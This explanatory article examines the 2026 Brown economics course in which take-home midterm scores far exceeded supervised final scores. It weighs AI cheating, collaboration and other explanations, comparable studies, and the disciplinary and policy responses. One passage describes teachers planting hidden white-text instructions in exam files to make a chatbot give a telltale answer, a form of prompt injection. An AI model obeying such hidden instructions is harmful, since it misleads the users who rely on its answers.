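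Could collaboration alone have produced so many perfect scores? Suppose a fraction q of the students could earn 100 unaided, and the class splits at random into groups of k students who all copy the best exam in their group. The expected share of perfect scores is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

The actual share was 40 out of 86, or 47 percent. If 10 percent of students could earn 100 on their own, groups of six would be enough. If only 2 percent could, the groups would need about 31 members.

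Nobody scored 100 on the final, which suggests that few students could have done so alone on the midterm, though unlimited time would have helped them. Groups can combine partial answers and outscore their best member, so smaller groups might have been enough. Collaboration could explain many of the high scores and the identical exams. It does not explain why so many students gave the same proof as ChatGPT, unless somebody in the groups had used it.

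Students can also score higher on unsupervised exams without ChatGPT. Scores on Myers's exams were "notably elevated" when he gave them online during the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released in 2022.

The main innocent explanation for the gap is that the midterm had no time limit. A careful student who needs six hours for a set of proofs could honestly earn 100 on the midterm and run out of time on a three-hour final. That student would also have had a reason to drop the course when Serrano changed the format.

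But the time limit does not explain the identical exams or the contrived proof. It is also unlikely to explain the largest drops. Students 52 and 54 went from 100 to below 20. Someone who can solve hard problems slowly should still be able to earn more than a fifth of the marks in three hours.

### Other explanations for the low final scores

The final may have been harder than the midterm. Finals often cover a whole course, while this midterm can only have covered what the class had studied by 5 March. A harder exam could lower even honest students' scores. But finals in earlier years presumably covered the whole course too, and their averages never fell below 65. Difficulty would explain the record low only if this final was unusually hard, and none of the news reports suggests that it was.

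Some large drops may also have occurred because students who had just scored 98 felt they could stop studying, but Serrano had warned the class that he expected to void the midterm, which gave students a strong reason to study. Those who had cheated may have had too much to catch up on by May, but then cheating would still be part of the explanation.

Anxiety after the shooting could explain some missed finals and some low scores, since students who came may have found it hard to concentrate for three hours. But it does not explain why so many of those who left had perfect midterms, and it cannot explain answers students wrote at home in March.

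Other students gave up. The College Fix quotes Serrano as saying that "quite a few" students signed the final and handed it in blank. But only three students scored zero, so unless Serrano gave marks for blank exams, at most three students handed one in.

More students may have stopped partway through, but that would not explain the whole shortfall. Six of the 19 failing scores are public and add up to 72.5 points. If the other 13 averaged 20, the 40 students who passed averaged only about 63. Even without the failing students, the class average would then be lower than that of any earlier class.

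All these explanations leave the record midterm average untouched, because the class earned it two months earlier.

### Records that could test the explanations

The exams themselves, together with ordinary course records, could settle much of this.

| Explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| AI | All 86 midterms, compared with many chatbot answers to each question; students' chat histories, if they agreed to share them |
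| Notes or books | The textbook and lecture notes, searched for the contrived proof |
| Working together | Matching wording and mistakes, compared with who studied together |
| Unlimited time | Supervised scores on similar questions with and without a time limit |
| A harder or broader final | Scores on the questions about material taught before March; another economist's rating of this final and earlier ones |
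| Little study | Attendance and weekly exercises before and after the midterm |
| Anxiety about classrooms | The same students' scores on other in-person exams that spring |
| Giving up | Unanswered questions and the times at which students left the final |

In a Slashdot discussion of Whitford's article, one reader suggests giving students the same test at home and then in class. The questions would no longer differ, though students would have seen them before. If many still did badly in class, it would be hard to believe that they had solved the questions alone at home. Another reader proposes a three-minute oral exam for each student.

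Readers of a post by the economist David Friedman discuss a similar idea, that Serrano could have asked students with suspiciously good midterms to explain some of their answers. One reader objects that showing an answer is correct is not the same as coming up with it. A student could indeed learn ChatGPT's proof well enough to defend it, so a good explanation would not prove that the student had worked alone. Failing to explain an answer, especially soon after the exam, would be stronger evidence that the student had help, but it would not show whether the help came from a chatbot or a friend.

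### Cheating, and cheating with AI

People who see the chart often treat three claims as one: that the midterm did not measure what students could do unaided, that many students broke the rules, and that those students mainly used AI to do it.

The midterm was almost certainly a poor measure of unaided ability. The average was far above normal even though it was a harder exam, and several students with perfect scores earned less than 20 on the final. This conclusion holds whether students used a chatbot, a book or a friend's help. Extra time may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

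There is also strong evidence that many students broke the rules. Some exams were identical, some students gave the same contrived proof, and more than half of the students with perfect scores left. Honest work is a poor explanation for this combination. The exact number of students who broke the rules is uncertain, but Whitford's "dozens" is reasonable.

One reader of Why Evolution Is True bets that the students didn't think they were cheating, because the rules of take-home exams are unclear. Some might honestly have thought they could discuss a question with a friend. It is less plausible that they thought a closed-book exam allowed them to ask ChatGPT for the answers, particularly after signing an integrity pledge.

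AI was probably the main means of cheating, but this is less certain than that students cheated. Plagiarism Today's *AI Comes to the Ivy League* (2026) finds the evidence of cheating convincing but says that most of the class used "AI, or something else". A Slashdot reader points out that nobody needs AI to cheat on a take-home test.

AI is a better explanation than collaboration alone, partly because anyone could have used a chatbot. A student who copies from a friend needs a friend who can solve the problems, and scores on the final suggest that few people in the class could. A mathematics teacher commenting on Friedman's post describes a student photographing a midterm with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which solved it perfectly in less than a minute. The contrived proof is also evidence of AI use. Students may well have combined AI with collaboration by sharing ChatGPT's answers.

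In *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity*, an open letter to fellow law professors at Emory University, Sag calls the episode a "natural experiment" in what happens when students use AI on exams. In a good natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control change one factor and leave the others much the same. But the take-home format gave students unlimited time and access to AI, books and friends all at once. There is also no earlier take-home exam to show how much students would have gained without AI.

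Students in the course could help answer this, but the articles by Pascual, Gioino and Svrluga do not quote any. Ms. Behavior's *From Tragedy to Betrayal*, from a podcast for student-conduct professionals, notes that Whitford's article does not either. The Brown Daily Herald quotes three Brown students but does not identify any of them as members of Serrano's class. They mention lack of time, practice exams that reveal what to expect, and pressure from grading on a curve as reasons for cheating.

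The podcast's hosts suggest offering students immunity from suspension if they help explain what happened. They expect motives to vary. One student may have been a murder victim's roommate, another may have feared losing a place at medical school, and another may always have cheated. Interviewing students could also show how many used ChatGPT themselves and how many copied from someone who had. Students might still hide their worst conduct, so anonymous answers would probably be more reliable.

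### Did relying on AI reduce learning?

Sag thinks the figures also suggest lost learning. If students had ChatGPT write their proofs all semester, they would have had little practice by May. AI could then have widened the gap both by raising midterm scores and by lowering final exam scores.

Using AI on the midterm alone probably did not affect learning this much. A student who cheated once would have missed the benefit of preparing for one exam, but still had two months to study. Regular use on the weekly exercises would have mattered more, because students practised writing proofs in them. Serrano has not published evidence of how this class completed those exercises.

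Other evidence makes the explanation plausible. The Decoder mentions two large studies in which supervised exam scores fell where students relied on AI for homework. Sylvia Kuo, who also teaches economics at Brown, told the Herald that her students' exam scores had fallen over the past year, although the content was roughly the same. She suspects her students are not doing the thinking they need to do to learn.

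The ECON 1170 scores can't show whether students learned less because they used AI or were weaker when they started the course. A score of 30 on the final could come from a student who began the course unable to write proofs, or from one who never practised because ChatGPT did the exercises. Telling them apart would require knowing how well each student could write proofs in January and who did the weekly exercises unaided.

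## Do other comparisons of supervised and unsupervised work agree?

Other studies have mostly found effects in the same direction as the ECON 1170 scores. Since ChatGPT's release, grades have risen most where students work unsupervised, and school pupils who have AI do their homework have done worse on exams. But these effects are much smaller than the 47.4-point gap in Serrano's course. Few of the studies compare two exams taken by the same students, so most are relevant to only part of that gap.

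### Online exams in spring 2020

In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic forced American universities to move their exams online mid-semester, so many students took supervised exams in person and then unsupervised ones online, in the same course and with the same teacher. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) compared scores on the two kinds of exam for 1,998 students in 18 courses at Iowa State University.

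Scores on online and in-person exams were positively correlated in every course, with a combined correlation of 0.59. In semesters when all the exams were in person, scores from the first and second halves had a correlation of 0.74, which is about as high as one could expect. In the nine courses with data from both kinds of semester, the correlation was 0.63 with online exams and 0.74 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The online exams therefore ranked students almost as well as supervised ones did.

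Chan and Ahn also looked for signs of cheating. If weak students had cheated most, those with low in-person scores should have done better online than their earlier scores predicted, but they did not. Chan and Ahn concluded that cheating either was uncommon or did little to raise scores, though they conceded that the data would also fit a class in which nearly everyone cheated.

However, a correlation does not measure score inflation, because it would stay the same if every student gained 20 points by taking the exam at home. Chan and Ahn chose correlation because they think teachers can correct an inflated average, for example by asking harder questions. Some earlier studies they cite found no difference in average scores, while others found that unsupervised students scored higher, by anything from a few percent to nearly 20 percent. Even the lower estimate for ECON 1170 is a larger increase,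 at 24 points on a normal average of 72.5, or about a third.

Chan and Ahn's study is good evidence about unsupervised exams in 2020 but provides little evidence about those in 2026, because the Iowa State students took their exams more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Students who didn't know the material could then struggle to find the answers even with Google, but a chatbot makes them easy to find. Chan and Ahn mention the growth of such tools as a reason to rethink online exams, and add that if cheating became more common, future correlations would be lower than the one they found.

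### A Norwegian course that changed its exam

The closest parallel to Serrano's change of format comes from a compulsory course in organisation and leadership at UiT The Arctic University of Norway. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) covers 1,066 students over five years. From 2021 to 2024, students took the exam at home and could use any resources, including AI. In 2025, they took it in person, under supervision and without aids. The course content, the grading criteria and the main examiner stayed the same.

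In Norway, between 3 and 6 percent of students failed in each of the take-home years, and 18.4 percent failed in 2025. Fewer students got Bs and Cs, but the share of As hardly changed. In ECON 1170, 19 of 59 students (32 percent) failed the final, and the best scores fell as well. The Norwegian results suggest that failures normally jump after a switch to supervised exams, but that a steep drop in the best scores is unusual.

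Because the old rules allowed AI, this study measures how much the exam format affects grades, not how many students cheat. It is also unclear how much of the change was due to AI. Students in 2021 did not have ChatGPT, yet they failed about as rarely as students in 2023 and 2024. If AI had kept many weak students from failing, failures should have become rarer once it was available. The paper treats a dip in failures in 2024 as a sign of this effect, but the failure rates ranged only from 3 to 6 percent, a difference of 6 students in a class of 200.

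The take-home format itself probably explains part of the low failure rate, since students had their notes and more time. The students of 2025 may also have learned less because they relied on AI. According to the paper, time pressure, the loss of all aids and exam anxiety may have contributed to the failures, so its comparison has the same problem as Serrano's, which is that several conditions changed at once.

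### The online entrance exam at UNAM

The National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) had a similar problem on a far larger scale. Its applicants used to take the entrance exam in auditoriums and stadiums, but in May and June 2026, more than 158,000 of them took it online for the first time. The exam software stopped them from opening other browser tabs and monitored them by camera and microphone, but it could not prevent them from using a second device.

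The exam has 120 multiple-choice questions. Mexico News Daily's *Inside the massive cheating scandal shaking UNAM, Mexico’s top university* (2026) gives the percentage of applicants who answered more than 100 correctly:

| Degree | 2025, in person | 2026, online |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 29.3 |
| Law | 3.7 | almost 19 |
| Science | 9.7 | 30.4 |

These figures measure score inflation if the exam and the applicants were otherwise similar. Raúl Rojas, who teaches AI and statistics, examined all the scores and concluded that almost half of the applicants had cheated. His estimate is well above the increase in the table, because even if every additional high scorer in medicine cheated, they would make up only about 20 percent of the applicants. For his estimate to be right, many other applicants must have cheated and either still scored below 100 correct answers or been able to reach 100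 without cheating.

Applicants could also have cheated without AI. The exam stayed open for 17 days, so people had time to leak or sell questions, and some applicants may have had someone else take the test. By late July, UNAM had annulled only about 2 percent of the exams based on its monitoring system. At least one applicant whose result UNAM annulled says he earned it by studying.

On 31 July, UNAM decided to hold a new exam in person, and its rector apologised (Periódico AM, *Repetirán examen de la UNAM de forma presencial; el rector ofrece disculpas*, 2026). Thousands of applicants who had won places through the online exam had to take this control exam to keep them. UNAM stressed that it was not accusing any of them individually (Aristegui Noticias, *Estudiantes celebran repetir examen en la UNAM tras trampas con IA*, 2026). In September, Toribio's *UNAM mantuvo examen pese a hallar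 trampas; irregularidades en prueba online* (2026) reported that the university had noticed irregularities from the start of the online exam and kept it running.

UNAM's exam suggests that inflated scores are common when people take important tests at home, but ECON 1170 still looks extreme. In each of these fields, fewer than a third of the online applicants answered more than 100 of the 120 questions correctly, a score above 83 percent. Nearly all of the students on Serrano's chart scored at least 85 on the midterm. His students had no camera watching them and no time limit.

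### Course grades before and after ChatGPT

Two studies used university records to examine grades across many courses. *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) uses data on about 37,000 students at an Israeli university. It compares courses in which at-home work and presentations made up at least 40 percent of the grade with courses in which they made up at most 10 percent.

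After ChatGPT's release, grades in the first group rose by about 1 to 1.3 points out of 100 relative to the second. Not every student used AI, so the gain for those who did must have been larger. Hausman and her colleagues estimated that gain at 3.5 points in 2022–23. Students with grades near the bottom benefited most, and the probability of failing fell by about 30 percent.

The Norwegian paper also includes the claim that weaker students gain most from AI, based partly on a review of earlier studies. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, reports that the journal that published the review has since retracted it over discrepancies. The Israeli results, which come from separate data, support the same claim.

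A gain of 1 to 3.5 points is much smaller than the 24 to 40 points estimated for Serrano's midterm, but it is a gain in course grades, which usually combine several kinds of work. If a take-home exam counts for 40 percent of the grade, an extra 24 points on the exam adds 9.6 points to the grade. The Israeli courses with much at-home work also had an average of 90, which left little room for improvement. The data end in 2024. Even with these allowances, the inflation in ECON 1170 was far above that in the average Israeli course.

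Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, examined about 507,000 grades in 319 courses at a large public university in Texas from 2018 to 2025. For each course, Chirikov used the syllabus from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, to calculate the share of required tasks that involved writing or coding. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of such tasks than in a course with none.

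The Decoder reports that the 13-point increase was in courses heavy on writing and programming. But few courses consist only of these tasks. They made up 24 percent of the average course, which corresponds to an increase of about 3 points. The overall share of A grades rose from 44 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2025.

Writing and coding tasks had little effect on the share of As in courses where homework counted for less than about 30 percent of the grade. The effect was 16 points larger in courses where homework counted for more, again comparing a course made up entirely of such tasks with one that had none. This is good evidence of grade inflation, because if AI had helped students learn, or if better students had chosen these courses, grades should also have risen in courses graded mostly on supervised exams.

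The Texas study contains no separate exam scores, so it can't confirm that supervised exam scores collapse where students rely on AI for homework, although The Decoder presents it and a study from China as confirming this. The Texas study also doesn't measure how many students cheated, since some courses allowed AI. It counts only writing and coding as exposure to AI, so a course built on mathematical proofs might appear hardly exposed.

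### Homework and exam scores in China

The Chinese study does include supervised exams. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one county for 30 months. They asked the pupils when they had first used AI and compared the scores of those who had started using it with those of pupils who never did. The two groups had nearly identical results before the first group started using AI.

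After about six months of AI use, homework scores were 18 percent higher than the normal average, and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. Scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. The average exam loss over all months since pupils started using AI was smaller, at 13 percent, because the effect built up over time. High school and college entrance exam scores were 24 and 18 percent lower for pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier, but only about 7 percent lower for AI users as a whole.

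About 81 percent of the AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that they had probably let AI do it. The learning losses were concentrated among these users. Users who spent as long on their homework as other pupils scored similarly to non-users on exams.

A similar calculation for ECON 1170 gives a similar pattern with larger differences. The midterm average of 96 is 32 percent above the normal average of 72.5, and the final average of 48.6 is 25 percent below 65, the lowest in earlier years. A learning loss like the one in China can't explain the high midterm average, but it could account for most of the final's shortfall below 65 if Serrano's students had relied on AI in the same way. However, the Chinese pupils' exam scores fell gradually over about six months, which is longer than a university semester, so Serrano's students would probably have had to start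 relying on AI before the course began.

The Chinese results are unusually large. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* compares the fall in monthly exam scores, 1.4 standard deviations, with the gain of 0.31 from an AI tutoring programme in Nigeria. Part of the contrast arises because Strömberg and his colleagues averaged each pupil's scores across seven to nine subjects. Averaging narrows the spread between pupils, so the same fall equals more standard deviations. Measured against the usual spread in a single subject, the effect is about half as large, which is still more than twice the Nigerian gain.

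The World Bank article also suggests that parents leaving to work elsewhere might cause a pupil both to turn to AI and to start doing worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that a fall of more than 20 percent in six months is extremely rare without AI, and found only five such cases among pupils who were not using it. Family problems are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, though they may explain some of it. The dates when pupils started using AI are also less certain than the scores, because pupils reported them from memory or from their account registration dates.

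### Does AI always reduce exam scores?

Two smaller studies of American undergraduates found no such loss. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Christian Rojas taught two sections of the same antitrust course. He encouraged 29 students in one section to use AI, gave them guidance and required them to disclose their use. He barred 28 students in the other section from using it. Both groups then took exams on paper without aids. According to UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*, the groups' exam scores and final grades did not differ measurably, although the students allowed to use AI reported spending less time on homework and exam preparation.

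With so few students, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. If individual scores typically lie 15 points from the average, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 8 points between the sections. A loss of 20 percent, or 14 points from an average of 70, would probably have been visible. The study measures learning rather than cheating, and it suggests that economics students can use AI all semester without doing badly on a supervised exam. But these students used it with a teacher's guidance, which differs from secretly asking ChatGPT for the answers.

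The second study, a randomised experiment, suggests that how students use AI matters. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates at Middlebury College, in Vermont, study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, some with AI and some without. The students took one test immediately afterwards and another a week later, both without AI.

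Students who had used AI scored higher on both tests, though their advantage was smaller on the second. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who let it write for them. The education blogger buildcognitiveresonance, in *the 50 percent problem*, objects that two sessions a week apart are nothing like how most students use AI. That is a fair objection to using the experiment to predict effects over a whole degree. But because Contractor and Reyes chose at random who got AI, their experiment is better evidence that AI can help some students learn than the Chinese study is.

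Serrano's colleagues at Brown have noticed a pattern closer to the Chinese one. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson, an assistant professor of economics, told The Brown Daily Herald that he had seen "perfect performance" on homework and "poor performance" on tests. He made homework count for less to give students less reason to hand in AI's work. Sylvia Kuo saw her students' exam scores fall over the past year, and their homework contained "weird answers" that reached a solution using terms she had not taught. She grades homework on effort, so her students had little to gain from a correct answer. A third economist, Rajiv Vohra, said that AI might be a problem in homework and take-home exams but did not appear to be one in exams taken in person.

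None of the three gave figures to the Herald, so we can't tell from their accounts whether a drop in scores as large as the one in Serrano's course is typical at Brown. But their accounts make it less likely that his students were the only ones in the department handing in work done by AI.

### Why do so few students admit to cheating with AI?

In May 2026, the journal Science published a study of more than 95,000 students, 9 percent of whom said they had used AI to cheat. At that rate, a class of 86 would have about 8 cheaters, whereas Serrano's estimate is at least 50. The two figures measure different things, because the study relied on students' admissions and Serrano inferred his estimate from one exam.

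Some students will hide cheating even in an anonymous survey. If only one cheater in three admitted it, the true figure would be 27 percent, still less than half of Serrano's 58 percent. Other students may not think of what they did as cheating, particularly where a teacher's rules on AI are vague.

The 9 percent figure is also from 2023–24, and students' habits have changed quickly. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found that more than 80 percent of students at one selective American college were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Most of that use may have been legitimate, but a student who already relies on a chatbot for coursework can easily ask it an exam question. Chatbots have also become much better at mathematics since 2024, so using one to cheat on a proof is more likely to raise a student's score.

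Estimates based on behaviour tend to be higher than those based on confessions. In the Chinese study, about 80 percent of pupils used AI by June 2025, and 81 percent of those users, or about 65 percent of all pupils, appeared to let it do their homework. The blogger buildcognitiveresonance puts the share at about half and calls that conservative. Both figures are close to Serrano's 58 percent, but some pupils who would let AI do their homework would not cheat on an exam after signing a pledge.

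Serrano's students also had more opportunity to cheat than many students in a large survey, who seldom take an exam without supervision. Everyone in ECON 1170 took one, and the format may have attracted some of them to the course. Finally, his class became known because its scores were so strange. Even if cheating were rare on most take-home exams, a few classes would have far more of it than the rest, and those would be the most likely to make the news.

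## What did Brown and Serrano do with the scores?

Once he had the final exam scores, Serrano voided the midterm, as he had told the class he expected to. He made the final worth 80 percent of the course grade and lowered his usual pass mark from 50 to 40, according to Aftermath. Nineteen of the 59 students failed. More would probably have failed with a pass mark of 50, since the class average was 48.6.

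The final originally counted for 50 percent of the course grade. If the weekly exercises counted for 20 percent both before and after the change, the midterm was worth 30 percent. The table shows how voiding the midterm would have affected five students' course grades, assuming each scored 90 on the exercises (an invented figure).

| Student | Midterm | Final | Grade with the midterm | Grade without it |
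|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5 | 95 | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| 22 | 55 | 59 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 41 | 94.5 | 37 | 64.9 | 47.6 |
| 52 | 100 | 19 | 57.5 | 33.2 |
| 57 | 100 | 0 | 48.0 | 18.0 |

Counting the midterm would have made little difference to Students 1 and 22, but Student 52 would have passed comfortably despite scoring 19 on the final, and Student 57 would have come within 2 points of passing despite scoring zero on it. Student 41 presumably failed with a score of 47.6, which is above the new pass mark of 40, so Serrano may have applied that mark to the final alone.

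Voiding an exam for the whole class does not require finding that any particular student cheated, but it also does not punish those who did. A student who cheated in March but learned enough by May still passed, and the 18 students who dropped the course avoided failing it. Any further penalty was up to the university.

### Serrano's complaint to the university

According to Gioino, Serrano sent his evidence to the dean of the college and the provost, but neither replied at first. He then took it to the Academic Code Committee and received a note calling the incident "a wake-up call". Whitford, in extracts reprinted by Why Evolution Is True, instead reports that Serrano submitted the data to the committee in May and heard nothing. After he went public in late June, Whitford writes, the committee asked him, through his department chair, to file a separate complaint against each student he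 suspected, with a copy of that student's exam.

Serrano may have received the note only after the publicity, or he may not have counted it as a response because it proposed no action. He told Whitford that the administration had been "meek". Fox News' *Ivy League professor rips university for lackluster response to alleged mass* (2026) reports that he criticised Brown again on 12 July in an op-ed for The Free Press, an online publication. He has also said that Brown would have done nothing if he had kept quiet, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Ivy League Professor Slams University Over AI Cheating Scandal Response* (2026).

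Brown's spokesperson, Brian Clark, told Whitford that the procedure is the same for one student as for several. He said that "multiple academic leaders" had explained to Serrano how to pursue the allegations formally, and that Serrano had not yet provided the details the committee needed.

Both accounts could be true. Clark gave no dates, so the committee may have ignored the data for weeks, as Serrano complained. Even so, it may not have been able to judge anyone from a list of scores. On 16 July, Svrluga reported that Brown was looking into what had happened in the class.

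Fifty separate complaints would have been a lot of work for both sides. The committee's process normally handles 100 to 145 students a year, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Guilty or not guilty* (2025), so Serrano's class could have increased the yearly caseload by a third to a half. An associate dean, Love Wallace, reviews each allegation and invites the student to discuss it. Students with no earlier violation can accept responsibility without a hearing, and their professor then chooses a penalty, from a warning to no credit for the course. Others go before the committee, which can suspend or expel students for serious or repeated violations.

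For a first offence, the committee may just reprimand the student and have them repeat the work. Serrano's students had in a sense already repeated it by taking the final under supervision, so for many of them a formal case might have added little beyond a disciplinary record.

### Why the scores do not prove individual guilt

If Serrano's estimate is right and exactly 50 of the 86 students cheated, the probability that a student picked at random cheated is 58 percent. Punishing the whole class on that basis would mean punishing 36 innocent students.

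58 percent seems to meet Brown's standard of proof. Wallace told the Herald that the committee uses a "preponderance of the evidence" standard, which Jonathan Pober, a former member, explained as "more likely than not". Read literally, the rule would let the committee find all 86 students guilty even if it knew that 36 were innocent.

Philosophers of law call this the gatecrasher paradox, after an imaginary rodeo where 501 of the 1,000 spectators got in without paying. Any given spectator more likely than not owes the organiser money, yet few people think the organiser should win a case against all 1,000. The 50.1 percent figure has nothing to do with what a particular spectator did, and a spectator who paid but threw away the ticket cannot rebut it.

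The 58 percent probability also depends on an estimate that 50 students cheated, which Serrano has never explained in public. If 42 had cheated instead, the probability would be 49 percent, and the same reasoning would clear the entire class.

Evidence about individuals, such as the contrived proof, can identify cheats much more accurately. If 60 percent of the 50 cheats and 5 percent of the 36 honest students gave that proof, about 30 of the 32 students who gave it, or 94 percent, would be cheats. So the committee's request for copies of the exams was reasonable, even if it came late.

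The paired scores on the chart also give some evidence about individual students. Student 54, who fell from 100 to 16.5, is a much stronger suspect than a student picked at random. But a student can do terribly on one exam because of illness or panic, and the committee would have to hear that explanation before ruling. The 27 students who did not take the final have no second score.

### Ways to identify individual students

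Matching answers were the best evidence Serrano had, since many students gave the same contrived proof as ChatGPT and some handed in identical exams. The main risk is that honest students' answers can also match, for instance because they learned the same method in a review session. A match also doesn't show who copied from whom, so a student whose friend secretly photographed their exam would look as guilty as the friend.

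Serrano could also have failed students who obviously could not explain their answers, as Friedman suggests in *AI and Exams*. Friedman concedes that this would have meant extra work and doubts that Brown would have supported it. The work would have been manageable, since questioning the 40 students with perfect scores for 15 minutes each would have taken 10 hours.

Honest students may freeze when questioned, particularly by a professor who has just accused the class of cheating. If one honest student in ten did so, questioning all 86 would fail three or four innocent people. It would be safer to question only those whose answers already looked suspicious, which in the example above means 30 cheats and about 2 honest students. If 70 percent of those cheats and 10 percent of those honest students failed to explain their work, the two tests together would identify 21 cheats and, on average,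 0.2 innocent students, but would miss the other 29 of the 50 cheats.

Who questions the students also matters. The hosts of Ms. Behavior wonder whether Brown's conduct staff could have reviewed the evidence with Serrano as partners. They recall a student in a dissertation who thought that his hearing officer had treated him fairly but that the professor who reported him had not wanted to hear his side.

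A teacher can also set a trap by hiding an instruction in the exam file, perhaps in tiny white letters, that tells a chatbot to use an odd word or an unnecessary step. A student who pastes the whole file into a chatbot may then hand in the telltale answer. But the trap doesn't work on anyone who retypes the question, and a careful student will delete the odd word. It can also catch innocent people, such as a blind student who hears the instruction through software that reads the file aloud and follows it in good faith. The trap has to be set before the exam, so it could not have helped Serrano afterwards.

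AI detectors, programs that estimate how likely it is that a chatbot wrote a text, are the weakest of these methods. Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) warns that they miss AI text, flag human writing, and are biased against non-native English speakers. Detectors also cannot distinguish a student who had a chatbot correct the grammar from one who had it write everything. Of 13 comparable universities, seven discouraged or declined to endorse detectors, and none endorsed them. Proofs are even harder for detectors to judge than essays, because much of a proof consists of symbols and stock phrases.

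Asking a chatbot whether it wrote something is even worse. In 2023, a professor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' papers into ChatGPT, asked if it had written them, and gave the whole class an incomplete when it answered yes, according to Gizmodo's *A Professor Flunks an Entire Class, Saying All the Students Used ChatGPT*. The university later cleared most of the class, Fortune (2023) reports. The comparison Serrano's graders made was more sensible because anyone with the exams can check it.

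Brown's committee prefers to look at how a student produced the work. Wallace told The Brown Daily Herald that in AI cases it seeks "evidence verifying a student's writing, rather than verifying generative AI". For a set of hard proofs, that evidence could be pages of failed attempts. Such pages are a good defence, but throwing them away in March does not show that a student is guilty.

Confessions avoid most of these problems, and another Brown economist, Alex Poterack, has obtained them. In spring 2023, he saw students looking at one another's papers during a final exam and filmed them with his phone. He then told the class that anyone who confessed would get no credit for the course but face no formal case, and that he would report the rest of those he had caught. Many students confessed, including some he had not caught, but some of those on video did not. Serrano could have made a similar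 offer, but he had no video, so his threat to report the others would have been less convincing.

### Should universities "de-emphasize punishment"?

On 7 July, the day before Whitford's article appeared, Brown published the findings of its committee on generative AI. The provost had appointed the committee in March 2025, and it delivered a draft in February 2026, before Serrano's midterm, so the draft was not a response to his class. But Brown kept revising the text until July and had time to take the case into account.

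The committee recommended that Brown publish basic rules on AI use for the whole university and let departments and teachers depart from them. It also recommended that Brown train staff, offer more AI tools and update the academic code. One reason for clearer rules was that 66 percent of course syllabuses in 2024–25 had no policy on AI.

Of the 105 faculty members who gave the committee feedback, 75 percent were worried about students cheating and 95 percent about students learning less in the long term. Of the undergraduates who responded, 74 percent were worried about cheating. The committee warns that these volunteers were not a representative sample, so Whitford's claim that three-quarters of Brown's professors are worried about cheating is too strong.

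The committee's most controversial advice is the last of its ten principles, "De-emphasize punishment". The committee advises Brown to avoid "highly restrictive and punitive rules" on AI because nobody can check with complete accuracy whether a student used AI, norms will probably change, and students and teachers will talk more openly if the conversation is not about punishment. Elsewhere the committee cites research suggesting that punitive or unclear policies make students secretive and ashamed.

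Why Evolution Is True calls this "softness on cheaters" and suggests that Brown may regard students as victims, or as customers who have paid for good grades. The post offers no evidence for either motive, and neither fits well with the committee's other advice. The committee also lists ensuring academic integrity among its principles and wants Brown to enforce "bright lines" against misuse. It proposes judging help from AI like help from a person, and calls paying a service to solve a problem on a take-home exam "completely unacceptable". By that standard, having ChatGPT answer Serrano's midterm was cheating.

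The committee's first reason is still weak. Universities are rarely certain about cheating, and Brown's standard of proof doesn't require certainty. Economists would add that deterring offenders takes a larger penalty when they are harder to catch. If the chance of getting caught falls from 20 to 5 percent, the penalty must be four times as large to keep the expected penalty the same. But harsher penalties also do more harm to students the university wrongly convicts, and AI makes such mistakes more likely. Supervised exams are attractive because they make cheating harder without requiring anyone to guess who cheated.

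The Brown University *Academic Code* (2022) already urges teachers to avoid procedures that make it easy to get unauthorised help, and a closed-book exam at home is a clear example.

### New rules for the next academic year

Serrano has permanently stopped giving take-home exams, and his weekly homework will no longer count towards the grade. "It's too easy for students to succumb to temptation," he told Gioino, adding that universities must be ready to impose consequences when safeguards fail. He was kinder about the AI committee than about the administration, saying in The Brown Daily Herald's *University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks* (2026) that the committee had done "a decent job".

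His rules remove most of the reward for cheating on homework, but they also remove one reason to do the homework. Students who skip it will lose practice in writing proofs and may not realize this until the exam. The ban on take-home exams also has a drawback, because some problems need more thought than a three-hour exam allows. As a compromise, Friedman suggests that teachers can keep using take-home tests to find out what students have learned, as long as students know the results won't affect their grades.

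Brown set up a second committee to draft the university-wide rules. In August it shared sample statements on AI that teachers could put in their syllabuses, and it planned to spend the autumn discussing with staff and students whether Brown should have a common policy.

In an interview that Brown University (2026) published on 20 August, Michael Littman, the associate provost for AI, said it was hard to hold students to a standard that no one had stated. Many courses have not stated one, but Serrano's midterm was closed-book. The interview does not mention Serrano's class. Brown was still planning to update its academic code at that point, and no ruling on any of Serrano's students had become public by early December. Universities normally keep disciplinary cases confidential, so some students may have faced the committee without anyone outside Brown knowing.

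## How did the media present the chart in July 2026?

Most outlets reported the two averages correctly to within a point. Some presented mass cheating with AI as Serrano's suspicion, while others presented it as an established fact. A few small errors also spread from one article to the next.

### From the student newspaper to the Washington Post

The story came out in two parts. In April, The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams* (2026) reported the midterm scores and the signs of AI use and copying. It appeared no later than 28 April, when the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026), a series of blog posts for academics in Los Angeles, quoted it. The midterm scores could not yet be compared with the final exam scores because students had not taken the final.

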